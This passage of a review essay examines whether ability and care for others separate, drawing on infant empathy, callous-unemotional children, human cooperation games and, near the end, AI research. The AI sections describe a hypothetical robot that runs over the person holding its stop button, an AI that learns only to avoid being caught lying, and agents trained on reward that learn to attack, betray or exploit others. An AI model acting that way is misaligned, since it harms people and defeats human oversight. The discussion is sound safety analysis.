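| 12 months | 1.10 | 14% |
| 18 months | 1.29 | 41% |

Even at three months, infants showed more than twice as much concern as they did during neutral scenes, such as the mother reading aloud from a science textbook (0.25). Their own distress was no higher than in the neutral scenes, contrary to Hoffman's account.

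Helping appeared months later than concern and depended more on who was hurt. At 18 months, infants showed no more concern for their mother than for the experimenter, but 37% tried to help their mother and only 10% tried to help the experimenter. The infants may have been shy with a stranger, or they may have learned that comforting their mother gets them a hug. Only the second explanation would make the helping self-interested. Still, infants who showed more empathy at three to six months were more likely to help someone at 18 months.

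Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, object that a furrowed brow can also mean surprise, and that nothing surprising happens when a mother reads a textbook. They followed 127 infants and compared their reactions to an experimenter who cried and one who laughed. At six months, infants scored 0.32 for concern when the experimenter cried and 0.15 when she laughed, a reliable but small difference. Infants who showed more concern also tended to be more distressed themselves (a correlation of 0.42), but this correlation had disappeared by 10 months. Between 10 and 18 months, concern for the crying experimenter rose steeply, while the reaction to laughter did not. Paulus and colleagues conclude that true concern emerges gradually in the second year from a more general tendency to react to others' emotions.

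The two studies also differ on whether caring is tied to understanding from the start. Both rated *inquiry*, meaning an infant's attempts to find out what is wrong, such as looking back and forth between the victim's face and her sore finger. Davidov and colleagues found that inquiry and concern correlated at between 0.53 and 0.62 at every age. In Paulus and colleagues' study, the correlation for the crying experimenter was 0.02 at six months and 0.56 at 18 months. Coders watching a single minute of video may rate an attentive infant highly on both, which would inflate these figures. But if the correlation really starts near zero, understanding and concern begin separately and become linked as the child develops. That would fit with the emotional part of empathy emerging before the cognitive part, which is what most researchers believe, according to *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*.

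Infants may start comforting others a little earlier than the Jerusalem figures indicate. *Early empathy development* reports a few cases at nine months in both Uganda and the UK.

Researchers have also tested whether infants prefer those who help. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill, a second character who pushed it up and a third who pushed it down. Most infants reached for the helper. Later, 37 laboratories on five continents tried to replicate the experiment, testing 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and including 567 in the analysis. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 49.34% chose the helper, about what we would expect by chance. When the climber was a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. A later correction to the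 statistics left the conclusions unchanged.

This is strong evidence against the preference in the hill scene, but other scenes may elicit it more reliably. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, older infants looked longer at a helper in a scene with a ball. Even a reliable preference for helpers would be weak evidence of concern, because a purely self-interested infant should also want to be near someone helpful.

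Sharing at a cost comes much later. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, gave 229 Swiss children aged three to eight three choices about sweets for themselves and an anonymous partner. These are the results when the partner came from the child's own playschool, kindergarten or school:

| Percentage choosing one sweet each | Age 3–4 | Age 5–6 | Age 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
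| when the alternative was two for me, none for the partner | 9% | 22% | 45% |
| when the alternative was one for me, none for the partner | near chance | near chance | 78% |
| when the alternative was one for me, two for the partner | near chance | near chance | 80% |

The apparent growth in care in the top row is ambiguous, as in the dictator game, because a child may share out of more care, less appetite for sweets or a rule about fairness. In the other two rows the child gets one sweet whatever happens, so appetite can't explain the choice. If care for the partner had grown, older children would have given the partner the extra sweet in the last row, but four out of five refused. The proportion who gave the partner as much as possible in both of the last two rows fell from 43% at age three to four to 16% at age seven to eight. Random choice would produce 25%, and the youngest group had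 only 23 children. This makes the early generosity uncertain, but not the later preference for equality.

Fehr and colleagues suggest that children may learn at school that equality is a rule, and may also become more sensitive to what others think of them. But only 12% of the oldest children shared when it left them with less and the partner came from another school. *Egalitarian preferences in young children* reports that later studies also find children becoming more egalitarian between the ages of three and eight, though cultures differ in when children start to object to having more than others.

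A toddler who comforts a hurt adult and an eight-year-old who divides sweets equally may have different motives. The toddler responds to visible distress and gives up little, whereas the eight-year-old gives up a sweet for someone who is absent. Neither finding suggests that children become kinder by wanting less for themselves.

### Children with callous-unemotional traits

Some children still show little guilt or concern well after most children have developed both. Researchers usually measure these callous-unemotional traits by asking a parent or teacher. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, which has 24 items. One item covers whether the child does not care who gets hurt when pursuing what he or she wants. Another covers whether the child cares about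 doing well at school or work, and a "no" raises the score.

The inventory's item about school makes it harder to tell whether concern and drive are separable. A callous child with strong ambitions scores lower than an equally callous child with none, so the inventory itself creates a small link between low concern and low drive.

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in these traits is genetic. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the larger of Tomlinson and colleagues' two samples, with 13,486 British seven-year-olds, callous-unemotional scores correlated at 0.65 between identical twins and 0.37 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of the genetic share:

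2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56

The rest of the identical twins' similarity, 0.09, is due to growing up together. The remaining 0.35 covers experiences that only one twin has, plus measurement error. Tomlinson and colleagues' full model gives almost the same estimates, with 0.59 for genes, 0.07 for shared upbringing, and 0.34 for individual experiences and measurement error. Across studies of children and adolescents, the genetic share ranges from 36% to 67%.

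The best-known early estimates come from Essi Viding and colleagues, who in 2005 used teachers' ratings of seven-year-olds to put the genetic contribution to very high callous-unemotional traits at 67%. They also divided antisocial children by whether they were callous. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives their genetic estimates for antisocial behaviour as 81% in the callous group (margin of error 50% to 112%) and 30% in the other (−10% to 70%). This difference suggests that the two groups misbehave for different reasons, but the margins of error overlap.

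A highly heritable trait can still change. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) analysed 8,958 twin pairs between the ages of 7 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in children's starting levels of these traits, but 43.6% of the differences in how those levels changed.

These estimates don't show whether low concern and strong drive have the same genetic source. To find out, researchers would have to test whether one twin's callousness predicts the other's appetite for reward more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs.

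### How a child might fail to learn concern

Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner proposed in 2019 that callous-unemotional traits develop from a combination of two weaknesses: low sensitivity to threat and low reward from *affiliation*, meaning closeness with other people. They call this the STAR model, for Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward. *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* explains that children learn an action is harmful partly from other people's distress or anger and from punishment. A child who finds none of these alarming learns less from them, and conscience develops poorly.

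Suppose a boy wants a toy that another child is holding, and having it is worth 5 to him. Snatching it will bring a scolding and spoil a friendly game. For a typical child, the scolding is worth −3 and the spoiled game −4. A fearless boy minds the scolding a third as much, and a boy who takes little pleasure in closeness minds losing the game a quarter as much.

| Child | Value of snatching |
|---|---|
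| Typical | 5 − 3 − 4 = −2 |
| Fearless | 5 − 1 − 4 = 0 |
| Little pleasure in closeness | 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 |
| Both | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Typical, but wants the toy more | 8 − 3 − 4 = 1 |

The boy with both weaknesses is the most likely to snatch, although he wants the toy no more than a typical child. The boy in the last row also snatches, but his fear and affection are ordinary. An observer could not tell the two apart by watching them fight over a toy. On the STAR account, a child with a normal or strong drive for reward and little pleasure in closeness should work as hard as anyone for a toy that nobody else wants, but less hard for a hug or a smile. If he is also fearless, scolding should have little effect on him, but a sticker or a sweet may work well.

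On this account, concern and drive only partly share a source. Concern grows partly out of the pursuit of reward, because closeness is itself a reward. But a child can find sweets very rewarding and cuddles hardly rewarding at all, so a strong general drive does not guarantee that the child will find closeness rewarding enough to develop concern. The calculation above also involves no concern, since a boy who leaves the toy alone only to avoid a scolding is like the employee who flatters the boss for a promotion. To explain concern, the model must also assume that, after enough such episodes, children come to mind hurting others even when nobody will scold them.

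Some evidence supports the role of fear. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* cites longitudinal studies that link fearlessness in children to later callous-unemotional traits. *Callous-Unemotional Traits in Adolescents' Daily Life* describes a review by Abigail Marsh and James Blair of 20 studies, in which groups with and without these traits differed in processing fear but not anger, disgust or happiness.

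Measurement is a weak point. *Hearing a Feeling* describes a 28-item scale that parents fill in to measure the two STAR traits. One item on the threat scale asks whether the child can tell from a parent's tone of voice that the parent is upset. A "no" could mean that the child is fearless, but it could also mean that the child reads emotions poorly or does not care about them. If the same parent also rates the child's callousness, some correlation between the two scales is inevitable.

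Early brain damage provides more direct evidence that children have to learn concern. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal general intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed little guilt. People who suffer similar damage as adults also make poor decisions, but they can usually still explain what a person ought to do. Anderson's patients reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do.

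The comparison suggests that this part of the brain matters more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it. The conclusion is tentative because there were only two patients, and their injuries differed from the adults' in extent and position. The patients also managed their own affairs badly, and in a gambling task they kept choosing cards that paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Like the adults with psychopathy who kept pressing for losing numbers, they pursued gains but learned little from losses. A single failure of learning could therefore impair both concern for others and the sensible pursuit of one's own interests without weakening the desire for gain.

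### Autism and Williams syndrome as converse cases

Children with callous-unemotional traits provide half of a possible double dissociation. The other half requires children who have intact concern but lack something that callous children have.

Autistic children typically have difficulty with tasks that require them to work out what another person believes, but they do show concern. *Predicting autism from young infants' empathic responding* (Paz, Roth-Hanania and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which autistic children aged three to five showed more concern when an adult feigned pain than during a neutral scene. However, autistic children's reactions are usually weaker than those of other children, including children with other developmental delays.

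Paz and colleagues found a similar difference before diagnosis. They followed 59 infants, most of whom had an autistic older sibling. Nine, all boys, were later diagnosed with autism. Between 6 and 12 months, those nine had an average concern score of 0.52 when someone in the room pretended to be hurt, compared with 0.95 for the others. They reacted much like the others to a video of a crying baby and to other people's joy. Nine is a small sample, and the gap may partly reflect how the infants express concern, because coders judge it largely from the face. Even so, autism affects concern at least somewhat.

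That does not rule out the double dissociation. Shallice required a cross-over between two patients, not a comparison with typical people, so autistic children need only show more concern than callous children and be worse than them at working out what others think. The boys in *Feeling, caring, knowing* fit this pattern. Together, the two groups provide reasonable evidence that understanding others and caring about them are separable. *The emergence of human prosociality* is consistent with this, concluding that in typical development, knowing how someone feels produces concern only if the observer also has some positive regard for that person.

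Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of more than two dozen genes on chromosome 7, separates sociability from general ability. Most people with the syndrome have mild to moderate intellectual disability and particular difficulty with spatial tasks, but they are unusually friendly and often approach strangers without hesitation. A callous child of ordinary intelligence would score higher than most of them on tests of ability but lower on seeking closeness, so the desire for closeness doesn't depend on general intelligence. The syndrome also fits the STAR model, which predicts that a child who is unafraid of strangers but loves company will not become callous.

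Sociability is not the same as concern, though. A child may hug strangers because hugging is enjoyable, and many people with Williams syndrome find it hard to keep the friends they make. Their friendliness is better evidence of a warm manner and a strong reward from social contact than of a willingness to give something up for others.

To show that concern and self-interest can separate in both directions, researchers would need to find children who care about others normally but have little drive to gain anything for themselves. Autism and Williams syndrome do not provide this evidence, because neither is defined by weak drive. The case for separating concern from drive in childhood therefore rests on a single dissociation, in callous children. Even that evidence is incomplete, because few studies measure how hard these children will work for a reward that affects nobody else.

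### How far warmth can change callousness

If children learn concern from affectionate care, warmer parents should have more caring children. Paulus and colleagues tested this by rating how sensitively mothers responded to their infants. Between 10 and 14 months, infants' concern for the experimenter grew faster if their mothers were more sensitive. But sensitivity by itself predicted growth in only this one of the six tests, which covered two victims and three age intervals. Between 14 and 18 months, infants who were easily upset and had sensitive mothers gained less concern than expected.

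Genes could also explain such correlations, because parents and children share them. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* acknowledges that heritable differences may lie behind links between parenting and psychopathic traits. Children can also influence how their parents treat them. A child who does not enjoy cuddles will probably receive fewer of them, and a researcher who visits the family later will find a cold parent and a callous child.

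Treatment studies avoid part of this problem by changing what parents do. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, children with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits benefit from standard parent training and from training in recognising emotions, but their behaviour remains worse than typical children's. Programmes adapted to these children's needs can achieve more. The remaining gap may exist partly because callous children begin treatment with more severe problems.

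The response also depends on the kind of callousness. Some callous children are highly anxious, and many have a history of abuse or other adversity. In Tomlinson and colleagues' twin samples, experiences the twins did not share explained more of the variation in callousness among more anxious children. In one trial of adapted parent training, anxious callous children improved faster than the others during treatment but lost their gains sooner afterwards. The STAR model describes a fearless child, so it does not fit these children well. A fearful child may hide or suppress concern that a safer home would bring out.

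Improved behaviour does not show that a child has come to care about others. Parent training commonly uses praise and rewards, so a callous child who likes rewards has a reason to behave well while they last. If the gains fade after treatment, the child may have been behaving well for the rewards, or the parents may have gone back to their old habits. To tell these apart, a trial would have to give children a chance to help someone when no adult is watching and there is no reward, both before treatment and long after it ends.

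## Ability, ambition and generosity in the general population

Callous children and imprisoned adults are unusual, so care and ability might be related differently in everyone else. Intelligence has almost no correlation with psychopathy, but more able or ambitious people could still be either more generous or less generous than others within the ordinary range. Psychologists have studied this mainly through people's self-descriptions, and economists through surveys and games.

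### Getting ahead and getting along

Psychologists sort most words for character under two headings. *Agency* covers qualities that help people reach goals, such as ambition and capability. *Communion* covers qualities that help people form and keep relationships, such as friendliness and fairness. The psychologist Robert Hogan called the matching motives "getting ahead" and "getting along".

Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, asked 1,808 people in six countries to rate themselves on agency (getting ahead) and communion (getting along). The two correlated positively, at 0.33 overall, ranging from 0.22 in Germany to 0.54 in China. If people usually got ahead at the expense of getting along, the correlation would be negative. A correlation of 0.33 still leaves about 39% of people above average on one and below average on the other.

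Agency mixes competence with drive, and communion mixes a warm manner with treating others well. Abele and colleagues therefore split each in two:

| Correlation between self-ratings | Warmth (friendly, caring) | Morality (fair, reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness (self-confident, able to lead) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Competence (capable, intelligent) | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Assertiveness, the part of agency closer to ambition, is only weakly related to either kind of communion. Competence is more strongly related to communion, especially to morality, though some of that link may reflect overlap in meaning between traits such as "efficient" and "reliable".

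People who think well of themselves may rate themselves highly on everything, which would inflate all four figures. In the American sample, people who rated themselves high on agency also tended to make implausible boasts about their abilities. People who rated themselves high on communion showed no such tendency, even about their virtue. This is evidence that deliberate flattery is not the whole explanation, but the sample had only 140 people, and a sincerely high opinion of oneself would also inflate the figures.

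None of these ratings measures self-interest itself. Someone who works hard to expand a charity is ambitious and would score high on agency without seeking personal gain.

### Do abler people give more?

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest survey on this question, covering 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey asked people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros or a local equivalent. People with higher altruism scores were also more likely to report donating, volunteering and helping strangers. The only measure of ability was people's rating of themselves, from 0 to 10, on the statement "I am good at math".

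Within countries, each extra point on the maths question was associated with an altruism score 0.044 standard deviations higher. Someone who answered 8 would score, on average, 0.22 standard deviations higher than someone who answered 3, and would have about a 56% chance of being the more altruistic of the two.

Income is a confound, because able people tend to earn more and can better afford to give. But the figure fell only to 0.039 when Falk and colleagues adjusted for household income, religion, health and opinions of public institutions. They did not adjust for education. Leaving it out exaggerates the effect of ability if prosperous parents both pay for schooling and teach their children to give. But if ability leads to more schooling and schooling makes people generous, adjusting for it would hide part of a real effect.

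A more serious problem is that willingness to take revenge and punish unfairness rose with maths ratings almost as steeply as altruism did (0.040). All the other preferences in the survey rose with maths ratings too. Perhaps able people hold stronger preferences of every kind, but some people may just favour high numbers on a scale from 0 to 10. The slope was steepest for trust (0.056), which the survey measured with only one such scale, and shallowest for patience (0.028), which depended mostly on choices between sums of money. We would expect this pattern if a habit of choosing high numbers produced part of the link.

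The link between maths ratings and altruism also varied widely by country. It was 0.16 in Saudi Arabia and 0.026 in the United States, and too small to distinguish from zero in Germany, Sweden, France and the United Kingdom. If ability itself produced generosity, the link should be more uniform.

### Intelligence in a repeated game

Games with real money don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play prisoner's dilemmas. Without telling them, the experimenters put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others. Two players who both cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who both defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50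 and the cooperator 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another; otherwise, each player got a new partner.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

The high scorers did not have to care more about their partners to do this. Suppose a player cares only about their own points and is choosing between two strategies. One is to reciprocate, which here means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. The other is to defect throughout. The player's expected total depends on what the partner does and how long the game is likely to last:

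| Chance of another round | Partner reciprocates: reciprocate / defect | Partner always defects: reciprocate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48 / 50 | 12 / 25 |
| 50% | 96 / 75 | 37 / 50 |
| 75% | 192 / 125 | 87 / 100 |

With a 75% chance of continuing, a game lasts four rounds on average. Defecting against a reciprocator earns 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, for a total of 125, whereas mutual cooperation earns 4 × 48 = 192. Compared with always defecting, reciprocating gains 67 points if the partner reciprocates and loses 13 if the partner always defects. A selfish player should therefore reciprocate if there is more than a 16% chance (13/80) that the partner will. When the chance of continuing is 50%, the threshold rises to 38%.

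Proto and colleagues also ran the game with a 50% chance of continuing. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session, where it rose. The researchers conclude that more intelligent players do not cooperate unconditionally. When asked afterwards, the two groups also did not differ reliably in how far they agreed that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

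Most of the difference arose after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Low scorers were more likely to defect then, which gained them 2 points immediately but risked a partnership worth 23 extra points in every later round. Proto and colleagues regard this as a lapse by players who know the better rule but fail to apply it when they could gain immediately. The two groups cooperated equally in a game where breaking a successful partnership brought no immediate gain.

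The defection also made the partner lose 36 points. Low scorers cooperated no less than high scorers at the start, which suggests that they did not defect because they cared less about their partners. High scorers were not especially gentle either. If anything, they were quicker to defect against a partner who had just defected, which taught partners that defection would not benefit them.

A follow-up experiment suggests that intelligent players cooperate when they expect cooperation in return. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent.

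But foresight does not explain everything. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009), in which one player could send money to a second, who then decided how much to send back. The second player had nothing to gain by returning any. Yet more intelligent players sent back more than others did after a generous transfer, and less after a small one. They seem to follow a stronger norm of repaying people in kind. This norm is not selfish, but it leads them to treat ungenerous partners worse than less intelligent players do.

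### Does thinking longer make people greedier?

These studies compare people who may differ in much besides intelligence. Experimenters can instead vary how much thought similar people put into a decision. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies in which people who decided faster were more cooperative. In one, players in an anonymous four-person public goods game contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait.

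Rand explains this with the *social heuristics hypothesis*. In daily life people meet the same neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes a habit. Unless players have time to notice the difference, they carry the habit over to an anonymous game played once, where cooperating leaves them worse off. If this is right, people who cooperate to their own disadvantage are following a habit they learned because it benefited them.

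*Registered replication report* (2017), proposed by Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen, combined 21 new runs of the experiment, using methods the laboratories had fixed in advance. Among participants who kept to the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the others, compared with 15.31 in the original experiment. When the analysis included everyone, time pressure had little or no effect (Medical Xpress, 2017).

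Excluding people who break the time limits can make time pressure appear to increase giving when it has no effect. Suppose half of all players give everything and decide in five seconds, the other half give nothing and take fifteen, and time pressure doesn't change what anyone gives. If the limit is ten seconds, only the givers in the time-pressure group answer in time, so the average contribution among those who comply is 100%. In the group that has to wait, everyone complies and the average is 50%. Including the late answers makes both averages 50%. The replication's results fit this explanation, in which cooperative people decide faster without the speed causing their cooperation.

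Besides imposing time pressure, experimenters have discouraged deliberation by tiring people out, giving them something to memorise, or telling them to follow their feelings. Rand's meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies of 17,647 people and found that intuition increased cooperation. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, later pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 people and found a much weaker effect, which was undetectable without the six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion over reason. Participants could take such an instruction as a hint to be kind, so it may increase generosity for reasons other than reduced deliberation.

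Results for plain giving are similar. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies of more than 12,000 people and found an average effect of intuition very close to zero, though different groups could show opposite effects. A newer meta-analysis, *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, links intuition to self-protection rather than general kindness. People who rely on intuition avoid being harmed, avoid harming others and dislike ending up with less than someone else.

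There is no good evidence that a few more seconds of thought make people more or less selfish. Reasoning models cooperate less than other language models in some games, but we can't assume that deliberation has the same effect on people.

### Cooperation as a means to one's own gain

Cooperation is evidence of a prosocial disposition only if it continues after the agent stops gaining from it. We call such cooperation *unconditional* here, and cooperation that stops at that point *instrumental*.

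It can be almost impossible to tell a generous player from a self-interested one by counting how often each cooperates. Suppose two people each play ten rounds of the Warwick game with a partner who reciprocates, and both know there will be ten rounds. The first cares about the partner and cooperates in every round, earning 480 points. The second cares only about points, so cooperates for nine rounds to keep the partner cooperating and defects in the last, earning 482. Their choices differ only in the tenth round, so researchers pay particular attention to last-round play in both people and language models.

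A player who defects in the last round may still care about their partner. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, people typically valued their own points nine times as much as their partner's. With these payoffs, someone with that weighting will cooperate in a final round only if they are at least 84% sure that their partner will too. If they expect their partner to defect, they will defect, just as a selfish player would.

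Proto and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of cooperation draw on different traits. The researchers also sorted students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference largely disappeared with experience. Intelligence had no reliable effect on the first round but a large one later. This resembles the cross-over that neuropsychologists look for, since agreeableness affected how people treated a stranger and intelligence affected how well they sustained a profitable partnership. The resemblance is imperfect because agreeable students may have cooperated at first out of trust that their partners would too, rather than concern for them.

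## Learning from reward and learning from people

The students in Proto and colleagues' study had lived among other people for about twenty years before they played, so nobody can say how they would have behaved with the same intelligence but no upbringing. A computer program can learn without an upbringing. It can master a game from its score alone, or learn to write by predicting what people have written. Comparing these two kinds of program helps to show whether warmth comes with competence or has to come from somewhere else.

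The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that competence does not guarantee warmth. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could aim only to make paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at finding means to ends, which is close to competence as defined earlier. An agent with this skill can predict that an action will hurt someone, but it will avoid the action only if it also cares about the harm. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at choosing means and still lack whatever makes moral truths persuasive. The thesis concerns only what is possible and does not predict which goals an AI will acquire from a particular kind of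 training.

### From search to ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more able than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever this is to its advantage, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

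Byrnes's argument starts from an AI that can build up companies for years or invent new sciences. An AI acting at random would almost never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the actions that work. He thinks only two explanations are plausible in practice. One is *consequentialism*, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that bring about the future it prefers. He does not mean the moral theory of that name. The other is *imitative learning*, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does it.

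A search for the best outcome is ruthless by default because it ignores anything its objective leaves out. In a February 2026 interview with Byrnes, the podcaster Liron Shapira illustrates this with a toy model by the investor Jaan Tallinn, in which a robot scores points by moving boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. Suppose the boxes are worth 10 points and the person has a 40% chance of pressing the button. Heading straight for the finish scores 6 points on average. If running the person over first loses one point to the delay, that plan scores 9, so the search selects it.

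A programmer can change the result by making the robot count the injury. If the injury does 5 points of harm and the robot gives harm a weight of b, the plan is worth 9 − 5b, and the robot spares the person when b is above 0.6. But a better search may find a plan worth 50 points that does 20 points of harm. A robot with b = 1 rejects the first plan (9 − 5 = 4, which is less than the 6 points it gets by sparing the person) and adopts the second (50 − 20 = 30). The robot now does more harm because it is better at finding plans, even though it gives harm the same weight as before.

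Byrnes adds that search can turn a kind-sounding objective into a frightening one. An AI that values a person's happiness may drug the person to make happiness as certain as possible, and one that learns lying is bad may learn only to avoid getting caught. The first example shows that ruthlessness and self-interest are different, since the AI gains nothing for itself by drugging the person. It gives huge weight to one narrow measure of the person's welfare and none to the rest. Byrnes told Shapira that "sociopath" is an intuition and not a technical term. The comparison is imperfect, because many imprisoned people with psychopathy pursue their goals badly.

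Imitation works differently from learning from reward, because a language model's prediction of the next word becomes its output. People can't learn in quite this way, since someone who hears a sentence still has to work out how to move their own larynx to say it. Byrnes argues that a language model isn't ruthless because most of the people it imitates aren't. If so, the model learns ability and decency together because both come from the same text, but that doesn't show that they would stay together under different training.

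Developers also train language models on reward, but Byrnes thinks this adds little to what the models learn by imitation. A model that predicts text gets a correction at every word, whereas a model that works on a maths problem for several minutes may learn only whether its final answer was right. In the interview he cites a paper's finding that reward-trained models seldom produce an answer that the original model would not have reached within a thousand attempts. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten yes-or-no choices, because ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 answers. Byrnes estimates that prediction contributes hundreds or thousands of these choices. He admits that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the companies' best methods, and one commenter on his post notes that reward training is a growing share of total training.

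The last step in Byrnes's argument is that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually either replace language models with something that learns from consequences or modify them to learn that way. Byrnes expects ruthlessness in both cases, but he does not think it is inevitable, because human brains also learn from consequences and most people are not ruthless. In his account, evolution gave people social instincts that play the same role as b in the robot example.

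### Agents that learned only from reward

Byrnes appeals to the experience of researchers who built reward-trained agents before language models became dominant. Their experiments allow a cleaner test than his thought experiments, because the agents started as randomly initialised networks and had never seen any human behaviour.

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which compared two simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but the agents fired more when apples were scarce, because removing the other player left more apples to collect. For example, if ten apples grow each minute and a player alone can pick eight, two peaceful players get five each.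 A player who keeps the other out half the time averages 6.5, minus the apples missed while shooting. If twenty apples grow each minute, both players can pick eight anyway, so shooting only takes time away from picking.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. Each wolf near the capture earns points, and earns more if both are near. Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks, which limits how complicated a strategy an agent can learn. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network helps an agent learn the harder strategy in each game, if that strategy leads to more points.

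No agent in either game had any reason to value the other's points. Greater ability therefore changed how the agents treated each other, in opposite directions in the two games, without making them care about each other. This is evidence against the idea that competence brings warmth, and equally against the idea that it brings hostility. The wolves' cooperation was instrumental, like that of Proto and colleagues' more able students. The networks were tiny by current standards, but larger ones would not have changed what earned points.

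Other researchers at DeepMind then tried adding a social motive to the reward. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from economics:

value = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Here α works like envy and β like guilt. In one of their games, Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Suppose an agent who never cleans ends with 10 apples and the other four players with 4 each, while an agent who helps ends with 8 and the others with 7 each. A selfish agent prefers the first outcome. With β at 0.5 and no envy, the agent subtracts half the gap between its apples and each other player's, so the first outcome is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the second 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and the agent cleans.

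Adding guilt helped groups cooperate in Cleanup. In a second game, Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, adding envy helped because envious agents punished those who took too much. But neither guilt nor envy is quite care for others. For example, an envious agent would refuse to let a partner have two sweets when it had one, as most of the seven- and eight-year-olds did in Fehr and colleagues' experiment.

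Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020) used a different social motive in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each agent a *social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology that expresses a preferred division of rewards as an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward)

The angle represents the ratio between an agent's reward and the rewards of others, with 0° for an agent that takes everything and 45° for one that ends up equal with the others. Agents lost points for straying from their own target angle. Agents with different targets behaved differently, and those trained in groups with mixed targets learned strategies that performed better and generalised more widely than those from uniform groups. Social motives therefore affected competence, though apparently because agents had to deal with more varied partners,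 not because they were kinder. Like a gift in the dictator game, the angle measures only a ratio, not how much an agent cares about anyone.

In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text adventure games containing more than half a million scenes. They used a language model to label choices for harm, deception and the pursuit of power, then compared agents' points with their conduct. Agents trained to maximise points tended to behave less ethically. But instructing language models to behave morally, or penalising harmful choices, improved conduct, and some agents did well on both measures. The trade-off partly reflects what the games' writers chose to reward. An agent that pursues points will learn to betray others if betrayal earns points, just as agents in the apple-gathering game learned to shoot when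 apples were scarce.

More recent experiments apply the same methods to language models, which start with habits they learned from people. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Dereck Piche and colleagues trained models by standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. The models were inclined to cooperate at first, but training made them opportunistic enough to exploit more advanced commercial models. An algorithm that accounts for how the other player learns produced more cooperative agents. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues changed the reward, training a model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a penalty for betraying a partner who had just cooperated or a reward for the players' combined points. A model that had already learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it this way, and some of the moral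 strategies carried over to other games.

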